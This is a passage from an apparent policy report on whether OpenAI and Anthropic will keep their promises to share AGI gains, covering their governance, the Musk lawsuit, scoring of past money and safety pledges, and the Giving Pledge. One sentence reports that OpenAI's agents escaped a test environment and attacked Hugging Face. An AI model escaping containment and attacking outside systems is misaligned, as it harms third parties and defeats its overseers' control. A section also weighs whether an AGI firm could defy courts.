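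The agreements passed their first anniversary in October 2026.

| Condition | Position after one year |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | In force |
| At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | Met about six weeks before the deadline |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The power exists, but critics doubt that the committee has enough staff |
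| The company's directors decide safety questions on the mission alone | Outsiders can't check |

The two separate directors are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent. The campaigners behind it had already complained to Bonta about the board in May. They cite a November 2025 warning from Not For Private Gain, which apparently works separately from them, that the safety committee consisted of a handful of part-time directors.

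The campaigners are right that the boards overlap. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the company did something that harmed the mission, most of the people who could dismiss its directors would be judging their own decision. Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to vote with them. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. But she said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

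OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit never lost control. In May, its trial lawyer, William Savitt, described OpenAI to reporters as a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization" (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). OpenAI can also point out that it appointed the second separate director on time, chose someone known for worrying about AI, and let him observe meetings of the company's board. These points are fair, but they don't answer the complaint about the other nine directors.

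The safety committee's power might matter most in an emergency, but management makes the day-to-day decisions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, an advisory group assesses each model, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office is investigating. OpenAI has since asked California's governor for stronger safety rules, including independent audits.

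That investigation shows that the attorney general is still paying attention. But he had the most bargaining power before he gave his answer on the restructuring, when OpenAI couldn't comfortably finish it without him. If he now thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement, he will have to prove it.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original promises. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million before he left, and in August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California. He argued that the founders had agreed to run OpenAI as a charity and had then turned it into a business for their own benefit. The main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He later added Microsoft to the case, accusing it of helping with the breach.

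Musk had to show that his donations and his conversations with the other founders had created a charitable trust, that the other founders had broken it, and that he had sued in time. He wanted $150 billion paid into a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). His argument depended on his donations, so an ordinary member of the public could not have asked for any of this.

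Musk had three years to sue, so his claim was in time only if that period began in August 2021 or later. OpenAI said that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the limits on investors' profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to throw the case out before trial because the dates were in dispute.

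On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jury finished while an expert witness, who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, was still testifying about remedies.

The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise, so neither the case nor the trial's more embarrassing testimony proves whether it kept its word. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would appeal. The judge thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding on timing, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Anyone relying on the case should still check what happened to the appeal.

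The deadline would also be a problem for other private enforcers. OpenAI changed over several years, through a new subsidiary, larger investments and then a restructuring. Someone who sues after the first step may be told that nobody has been harmed yet, but waiting until the harm is obvious may mean missing the deadline. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charitable trust case, but Bonta declined to join Musk's suit in 2025 and later accepted the restructuring.

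Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers used this to argue that he was trying to sabotage a rival. Their accusation may be fair, but few people without a large interest of their own would pay for a case like this.

### Who controls Anthropic's promises

Anthropic is not a charity, so who can replace its directors matters more than who can sue them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders effectively elects the other three.

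Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the trust is a "purpose trust", which the trustees manage to achieve an aim. Most trusts instead exist for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. According to lawyers quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce this one. Members of the public cannot, although the trust's purpose is to protect them.

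Its trustees own no Anthropic stock and do not share in its profits. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors. In late October 2026 they were the global health executive Neil Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat was empty. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees can advise and can change the directors, but they have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They also couldn't order the Public Benefit Fund to make a payment.

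The trustees also have a little less control over the board than four of its seven seats would normally give them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, one of the four is a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

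The board had an empty seat in October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trust has a majority only when it has filled all of its seats.

#### The founders' share

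Anthropic can't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the general vote by issuing more stock, and the founders keep their special share however much of their stock they give away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculated that they could part with 98% of their holdings and still have a say over the controlling vote. A founder who honours the 80% pledge therefore doesn't lose influence, which removes one selfish reason to break it.

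While all seven founders remain, any four can decide how to cast the founders' votes. If they can't form a majority, their votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so new shareholders couldn't replace all the directors at once. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees could become the most powerful people in the company when the founders who designed the trust leave.

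#### Changing the trust

Shareholders have had a way to bypass the trustees from the start. The lawyers who described the trust in 2023 wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Under an older charter described in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing the charter's provisions on the trust also required the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least three chosen by the trust.

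loops read Anthropic's charter in October 2026, just before the company replaced it for the listing, and found no provision that would let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. loops presumed that any override was in the trust agreement, which was not public. Stokel-Walker, writing after the prospectus came out, found that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

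An outsider should find out which votes count towards any supermajority. If the supermajority is a share of the general vote, the founders can veto a change by themselves. If it is a share of all stock, the founders have only about 9%. Amazon and Google together had 28% after the offering, although their shares normally carry no votes.

For the benefit promises themselves, the chain of control looks like this:

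| Decision | Who makes it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing from the fund this year | Anthropic's board | The trust, by replacing directors |
| Decline to add 2% after the share price rises | Anthropic's board | The trust, by replacing directors |
| Take shares back from the fund | Anthropic's board, unless unpublished terms prevent it | The trust, by replacing directors |
| Abandon a founder's 80% pledge | That founder | Nobody |

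The trust appears in three of the four rows, so its trustees come closest to representing the public at Anthropic. But their job is to make sure the company balances profit against the responsible development of AI, and they could do that well without checking how much money the fund had paid out.

Guardians who use their power can also expect resistance from investors and the parent company. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, kept an independent board when Unilever bought it, and in 2021 it announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, and seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension holdings, according to Fortune (2026). Other bad news also hurt the shares in those months. The board had not exceeded its powers, but Unilever kept the ice cream on sale by selling the Israeli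 business to a local company the next year.

### Whether a firm with AGI could ignore the courts

All of these routes assume that courts can still enforce their orders. A firm with AGI might have better lawyers than any opponent and be able to litigate indefinitely, and the government might depend on its systems for defence and tax revenue. In the most extreme case, the firm could refuse to obey a court order, and nobody would be strong enough to make it.

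The milder version doesn't require far-fetched assumptions. A government that runs its army on one company's models will hesitate to seize that company's bank accounts. Officials might also accept a fraction of what the company owes to keep the service running. Whether the extreme version is possible depends on how much the firm still needs from other people.

A firm with AGI would still need chips, at least at first. Nvidia, Google and others design them, TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even with very capable software, a firm couldn't quickly replace that supply chain. Governments already restrict chip exports, so they know how to use this dependence.

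Suppliers also have power over Anthropic. Zinner describes contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones release payments and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Suppliers negotiated these terms to protect their own money, and there is no evidence that any of them has used its rights to pressure Anthropic. Several also own Anthropic stock, which gives them a financial reason not to make it share its gains. If Anthropic withheld $100 billion from the public, Amazon's and Google's stakes would entitle them to about $28 billion of it.

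A state can cut power to a data centre, seize the site or arrest the firm's directors. Data centres are hard to hide or move because they are large buildings that use as much electricity as a city. A firm could copy its models to another country, but it would still need chips and electricity there, and the new government would have the same powers over it. The firm might choose a government that wanted the business and had no interest in enforcing a promise made to Americans. Widespread robotics or privately owned power plants would weaken these controls over time.

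Staff can also block a firm's decisions, though this doesn't always serve the public. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff had defeated the board, which was supposed to protect the company's mission. They might do the same to directors who broke a promise to the public, though their own shares would give them a reason not to.

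The East India Company's history is somewhat reassuring about governments' ability to control powerful companies. The company ruled much of India and had an army of around 200,000 men in the early 1800s, larger than most countries' armies, but it remained subject to the British Parliament. When it ran short of money in 1773, Parliament lent it more than £1 million, limited its dividends until it repaid the loan, and began to supervise its rule. However, many members of Parliament owned the company's stock, and the government did not take over India from it until 1858, 85 years after the loan.

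## Checking how AI firms have treated earlier promises

Almost nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can force either company to pay, so a lot depends on what the companies do voluntarily. Both made some of their promises long enough ago that outsiders can check whether they kept them.

### How to score a promise

Outsiders can start by listing a company's promises, each with its date and exact wording. Archived copies help, because companies edit their websites. The next step is to write down what would count as keeping each promise, before looking up what happened. Otherwise a critic of the company will tend to pick a strict test and an admirer a lenient one, probably without noticing.

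Each promise then gets one of four marks:

- Kept: the firm did what it said, by the date it gave if there was one.
- Changed openly: the firm announced that it was replacing the promise and explained why.
- Dropped quietly: outsiders found out from journalists or former staff, or by comparing two versions of a document.
- Not yet due: the date hasn't arrived, or the firm never gave one.

"Changed openly" isn't necessarily a good mark, because a firm could openly change every promise just before it came due and never pay anybody. It is also worth recording who gained from each change.

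The journalist Garrison Lovely did something similar with his own forecasts. In May 2025 he published *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* in his newsletter, Obsolete, and he graded the predictions there when the final terms came out in October. He had correctly predicted that the profit cap would go and that investors wouldn't get their money back. He graded his third prediction, that the nonprofit would receive tens of billions of dollars in compensation, as false because it got $130 billion. It was too early to grade the fourth, that the nonprofit would mostly spend its money on OpenAI's services for other nonprofits and governments. Because he had published his predictions in advance, he had to admit that OpenAI had done better than he expected on compensation.

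### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI introduced the cap on investors' returns in 2019, its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". A fair test of this promise is whether returns stayed capped at the agreed multiples and everything above them went to the nonprofit.

OpenAI loosened the cap before removing it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in about four years, and a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 619 times after ten. Investors who wait decades for their money can reasonably ask for some allowance for inflation, but 20% a year is far more than that. The public learned about the change from the press, so "dropped quietly" seems the right mark for the original fixed cap.

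The larger change began in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured into a more conventional company without caps (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). That December, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive stock and run charitable programmes but would no longer control the business.

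Elon Musk, civil society leaders, former employees and legal scholars opposed the plan. The Not For Private Gain coalition, whose signatories included former OpenAI staff and Nobel laureates, argued that no sale price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI.

In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman wrote in an accompanying letter that the company would move to a structure in which "everyone has stock", which meant ending the cap. The final settlement in October followed this outline and gave the nonprofit a 26% stake in place of the cap. The Information reported that the nonprofit's warrant for extra shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a $5 trillion valuation.

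The cap therefore counts as a promise that OpenAI changed openly. The change leaves the public better off if OpenAI becomes a modest success, but worse off if it becomes an enormous one. The nonprofit kept control, but this is weak evidence of OpenAI's goodwill, because the company had tried to end that control and the officials who could block the plan were scrutinising it. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the reversal in May but wrote that it would have "looked like principle" if it had come in December.

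#### Whether OpenAI had good reasons

OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was that it needed more capital. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance. Some investors evidently cared about the structure, since those in the last two rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed its restructuring deadlines, and SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment once the restructuring could go ahead.

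Critics doubted that investors cared so much about the cap. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a limit of 100 times the investment doesn't really constrain fundraising. His argument is convincing for the first investors but less so for later ones, who paid much higher prices and whose limits OpenAI had expected to set lower. An investor limited to, say, five times their money could reach that limit without OpenAI coming to dominate the economy.

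Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might need uncapped shares, but he asked why OpenAI also lifted the cap on earlier investments, such as those from 2019, which it no longer had to persuade anyone to make. He also didn't take the threat of refunds seriously, because investors who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion were unlikely to ask for their money back once the company was worth $500 billion.

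A better explanation is that Microsoft could block the restructuring, so OpenAI had to offer it something. Mowshowitz acknowledged that such obstacles might have left OpenAI with little choice. But if so, part of what Microsoft received for its consent came out of the nonprofit's share.

Altman's second reason was simplicity. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". Lovely replied that if competition was going to keep profits ordinary, the cap would never take effect and investors would have no reason to want it gone. This objection is good but slightly overstated, because investors will pay for a small chance of an enormous profit. They could want the cap removed even if they thought OpenAI would probably never reach it. In that case, the nonprofit's claim to profits above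 the cap was also valuable, and the nonprofit should have received a high price for giving it up.

OpenAI's third reason, that the nonprofit would have money before AGI arrives, is its strongest. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the nonprofit began 2025 with only about $14 million. OpenAI had promised it most of a possible fortune six years earlier, but the nonprofit became wealthy only when it received its new stock.

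OpenAI could have given the nonprofit both early money and a claim on extreme profits by granting it a smaller block of ordinary shares and keeping a cap on investors' returns at some very high level. Investors might have refused, but OpenAI has not published any evidence that it offered them this.

Critics also disagreed about how to value what the nonprofit gave up. According to Lovely, Mowshowitz thought that control alone should entitle the nonprofit to 20–40% of the business, before counting any profits above the cap. That seems too high an estimate of the loss, because the nonprofit still has control, though weaker than before. Mowshowitz thought the new control terms were better than he had expected. He also corrected his article, where he had first assumed that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share.

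Lovely also objected to the process. Legal experts told him that OpenAI should have had to show that the restructuring would advance its mission, and he suspected that the decision was really political, since both attorneys general are elected. He thought that a fully independent nonprofit with $150 billion and a mission to lobby for binding AI safeguards, for example, might have passed the test. OpenAI's board voted unanimously for the restructuring, which was much closer to what the company wanted.

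Much of the press treated the settlement as a victory for the nonprofit. Mowshowitz compared this to being grateful to a mugger who demands all your money and settles for half. The analogy is harsh, but he is right about how to judge the promise. The settlement should be compared with what OpenAI promised in 2019, because otherwise a firm could improve its record by proposing something worse and then partly backing down.

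### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI also changed how it described its purpose. American nonprofits state their mission in a yearly tax filing, and Gioino found six versions of OpenAI's mission in its nine filings for 2016 to 2024.

| Years covered | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Promised to benefit humanity, distribute AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible and share its plans openly |
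| 2018–2019 | Removed the sentence about sharing plans |
| 2020 | Minor rewording |
| 2021 | Changed "digital intelligence" to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and added a goal of deploying it responsibly |
| 2022–2023 | Added that AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | Cut everything except ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

Most of the criticism concerned the deletion of "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argued that it would make OpenAI's boards harder to hold accountable for safety. But two other deletions matter more for anyone hoping to share in the gains from AGI. Every earlier version had described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and promised to spread the benefits widely and evenly. OpenAI could give everybody a little and investors nearly everything without contradicting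 the latest version.

OpenAI replied that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". The short version wasn't new, since OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in its 2018 Charter. The Charter still says that benefits should be broadly distributed, and Delaware's attorney general made the company's continued use of the Charter's principles part of the settlement. So the deletions probably changed little in practice. The phrase "dropped quietly" fits, because OpenAI made the deletions in a tax form and an outside scholar found them, but the deletions matter much less than the removal of the cap.

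### What the firms have paid so far

The OpenAI Foundation set no time frame for its $25 billion commitment, as Newsday noted. In March 2026 it added a more useful promise, to spend at least $1 billion of that money within the year, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The $1 billion would go to life sciences, the effects of AI on jobs, protection against AI's risks and community programmes.

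By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the New York Times. The Foundation has kept its March promise if approving a grant counts as spending. If only payments count, it had until the end of December to pay the rest. An outsider who had written down in March what would count as spending wouldn't have to choose between these definitions now.

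The Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, so approving $1 billion is an impressive increase of roughly 24-fold in a year, and it had to hire staff to choose the recipients. But $1 billion is only 4% of the $25 billion commitment, which would take 25 years to fulfill at that pace. The $1 billion is also about 0.6% of the $167 billion that the Foundation held at the end of 2025. The 5% payout rule for private foundations would have required more than $8 billion, but the Foundation isn't legally a private foundation.

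Some of this money is also evidence against Lovely's fourth prediction, that the Foundation would mainly buy OpenAI's own services for other organisations. In October 2026 the Foundation awarded $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., through the second round of its People-First AI Fund. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). But these grants are only a twentieth of the approved money, so the prediction still isn't settled.

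Anthropic's promises are newer, and the firm has completed less of its giving.

| Promise | What had happened by early December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Put 5% of Anthropic's shares in the Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic moved 846.8 million shares to the fund, which it owns | Kept |
| Use the fund for public purposes | No announced payments or timetable | Not yet due |
| Match employees' gifts of stock | Lockups prevent most gifts until spring 2027 | Not yet due |
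| Founders give away 80% of their Anthropic stock | Dario Amodei has given away about 2% of his; there is no deadline | Not yet due |
| Give $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027 | The first $500,000 has gone to four local causes | Not yet due |

Anthropic has completely fulfilled only one promise in the table, to move stock from one part of the company to another, which it did within days of the announcement. The Bay Area pledge will be the first proper test, because it has an amount, a recipient and an end date. Canelakes lists the first recipients as a food bank, the charity GLIDE, a winter shelter and the firefighters' toy programme. If they and other nonprofits have received about $50 million by the end of 2027, Anthropic will have kept this pledge.

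Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, but it hasn't published how much of this it has paid. The money may be well spent, but a scorer should count it separately from the $25 billion and other gifts to charity, because research on the labour market can help the company's own planning and lobbying as well as the public.

### Promises about safety

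Few of AI firms' promises about money have come due, so outsiders have to look to the firms' safety promises for a longer record. Firms have made many of these since 2018, and some have already become expensive to keep.

**OpenAI's computing pledge.** In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

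That August, Altman described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This is a different promise, because "safety efforts" might include filtering out abusive messages, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. The original team, by contrast, worked on a problem that no customer was paying it to solve.

A lenient scorer could still mark the original pledge as not yet due, because the four years end in July 2027. The pledge has also become much easier to meet. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's total has since grown twentyfold, that would amount to only 1% of today's total. OpenAI could have passed that level without trying, and it hasn't published figures that would let anyone check. But it made the promise when it announced a particular team, and that team apparently didn't get the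 resources, so "dropped quietly" is the fairer mark.

The *OpenAI Report Card* counts Superalignment as the first of four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years. The others were AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its work, since a company can move the staff elsewhere, so the count is weaker evidence than the missing computing power.

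Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and in the first version Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up. In May 2025 Anthropic followed the policy despite the burden, applying stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without being certain that the model needed them. About a week earlier, though, it had narrowed the security standard for those protections, so they no longer had to guard against some sophisticated insiders.

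In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It now said it would delay development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

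Anthropic explained all this publicly, so the mark is "changed openly". The argument may be correct, but a company could use the same argument to keep a windfall and spend it on staying ahead. Of the changes to safety promises, this one is probably the most relevant to money.

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed some uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that global competition over AI had grown and that democracies should lead AI development. In the new principles, Google instead promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

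This case is hard to judge. Google added a note to its 2018 announcement saying that it had updated the principles, but readers had to compare the two versions to learn that the ban on weapons was gone. Still, the list had lasted more than six years, longer than OpenAI's cap lasted before the company announced plans to remove it.

#### Scoring many firms at once

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

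The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. A company got a point for each question where the researchers found enough evidence that it had done what was asked. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points (83%), while Apple got four (13%). The average was 53%.

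Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might have good reasons not to publish details of its security. The commitment also didn't suit some of the companies very well, because they hardly develop models of their own.

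A high score can also give a company credit for work it was already doing. One question was whether the company advances AI safety research, which OpenAI was doing long before it signed any commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what they changed because of a commitment, since outsiders otherwise can't tell whether it changed anything.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and afterwards, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. This promise is unusually easy to check, because a company either publishes a document or doesn't. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so. Writing a policy costs very little compared with training a model, so a 40% failure rate is discouraging.

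*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk. The paper assesses the companies' written commitments and doesn't test whether they kept them.

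| Study | What it measures | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | OpenAI, 83% | 53% (average) | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Strength of the commitments in safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | 18% (median) | Cohere, 8% |

The two sets of percentages aren't comparable. OpenAI's 83% means it provided evidence for most of a set of fairly loose commitments, while Anthropic's 34% means its written policy fell well short of a demanding standard. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% by that standard, so the low scores partly reflect the companies' own choices.

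Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some commitments also became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company weakened a commitment because it learned something new or because it wanted more freedom. Benefit promises need the same kind of log, though it would be short, since new information rarely changes the meaning of a promise such as 5% of a firm's shares.

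### Whether a safety record predicts a record on money

A firm that rewrites a safety policy when it becomes inconvenient may do the same to a giving policy. The same executives make both kinds of promise, face pressure from the same competitors, and rely on the same lawyers to decide how much discretion the wording gives the firm.

But a firm can have a good reason to change a safety promise. Researchers may discover that a test doesn't work or that a feared ability isn't dangerous. The timing also differs, because a safety promise can delay a product this month, while a promise to share a windfall costs little until the windfall arrives and then costs a fortune. A firm could break a safety promise because it is desperate for revenue and later share a windfall because it no longer is, or it could do the reverse.

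Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm would share a windfall, and that 80% of firms that would share one keep their safety promises, compared with 60% of firms that wouldn't. Learning that the firm kept its safety promises then raises the estimate from 50% to about 57%, while learning that it broke them lowers the estimate to about 33%. These percentages are invented, but a broken promise should usually change the estimate more than a kept one when most firms keep easy promises anyway.

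The record is too small to show whether AI firms can be trusted to share the gains from AGI. OpenAI had the best score on the White House commitments, but it also removed its profit cap. Anthropic had the strongest safety framework and later dropped its promise to pause, but its largest promises about money haven't come due. Most of the other companies in these studies have not promised the public a specific share of their profits, so they have no record on money to compare.

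The result can also depend on which promises are checked. OpenAI's computing pledge and Google's weapons ban are famous because the companies abandoned them, while journalists rarely write about a company that published a report on time. If a firm kept 30 of 40 promises, a critic could list the ten failures and two of the successes and report that it kept 17%. Its press office could list only the 30 it kept and report 100%.

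Firms that promise more have more chances to fail, so counting only broken promises favors firms that promise the public nothing or make vague promises. A company that promises only to "explore" something can hardly break its word, and it would score better than one that committed to a number and missed it.

A fairer sample would include every promise with an amount or a date that a company published on its own website in a chosen period, including little-known ones. A simple count would still give OpenAI's $50 million community fund the same weight as its profit cap, which might have been worth trillions. Scorers should report the money involved alongside the number of promises kept, and separately count those that required the firm to give something up when they came due.

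## Comparing with giving promises made outside AI

No firm has yet had to divide an AGI windfall, and AI firms' record is too short to show what one would do. But people outside AI have been promising to give away large sums for much longer. An outsider can start with how often people in a similar position kept their word (the base rate), then adjust for whatever is unusual about an AI firm.

To estimate how often wealthy people keep promises to give, it is better to follow everyone on a list made before the results were known, such as the signatories of a pledge, than to pick out striking cases. Chuck Feeney, who co-founded the airport retailer Duty Free Shoppers, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune while he was alive. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised to give away most of his fortune and went to prison for fraud. Neither case is much help in predicting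 what the next billionaire will do.

A study of signatories alone can't show whether signing a pledge made anyone more generous, so the comparison should also include people who didn't sign. The investor George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge, but Forbes estimates that he has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett, who helped create the pledge (Fortune, 2026).

There are good lists of personal pledges and corporate statements. The famous foundations and public funds tend to be the ones that lasted, so they are more useful for learning how an arrangement works than for calculating how likely it is to last.

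### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The promise isn't legally binding, and the organisers don't track who has given what. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, tried to work this out for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on large fortunes. They calculated the share that each signer had given like this:

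gifts so far ÷ (gifts so far + current wealth)

A signer who reaches 50% has fulfilled the pledge. For example, Laura and John Arnold had given away about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so they had given away 62% of the total.

| American signers | Number | Reached 50% | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2010, still alive and still billionaires | 32 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Signed in any year, since died | 22 | 8 | 43% |

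One in 32 is too harsh a measure of whether signers keep the pledge, because living signers can still fulfil it in their wills. The count also omits 11 surviving signers from 2010 who are no longer billionaires. Collins and colleagues think seven of them fell below a billion dollars largely because they gave so much away.

The formula also gives a low share for people whose investments do well, because it counts old gifts at their original value but wealth at today's value. Suppose someone with $10 billion gives away half, and the other $5 billion grows to $30 billion. Their share is 5 ÷ 35, or 14%. This donor hardly ignored the pledge, though a critic could fairly reply that it also covers the extra $25 billion.

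Collins and colleagues also excluded two signers, including Bankman-Fried, whom the Giving Pledge had removed from its website, and this makes the record look better.

The signers who have died are a better test because their deadline for giving has passed. Eight of the 22, or 36%, gave at least half. Thirteen gave less, though some of their estates were still unsettled, and the published counts don't account for the remaining signer. David Rockefeller had planned to leave most of his fortune to charity, but trusts for his children held most of his $3.3 billion estate, and he gave about a third. Albert Ueltschi put about half of his assets in trusts for his heirs before he died. Under his will, charities would have received nothing if the estate tax had not been in force that year.

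Signers can fulfill the pledge before the money reaches a working charity. The 2010 signers gave $206 billion, about $164 billion of it to private foundations. Barron Hilton, the hotel heir, fulfilled the pledge with 77%, mostly through a bequest to his father's foundation. In 2023, that foundation made $280 million in grants, about 4% of its $7.1 billion in assets.

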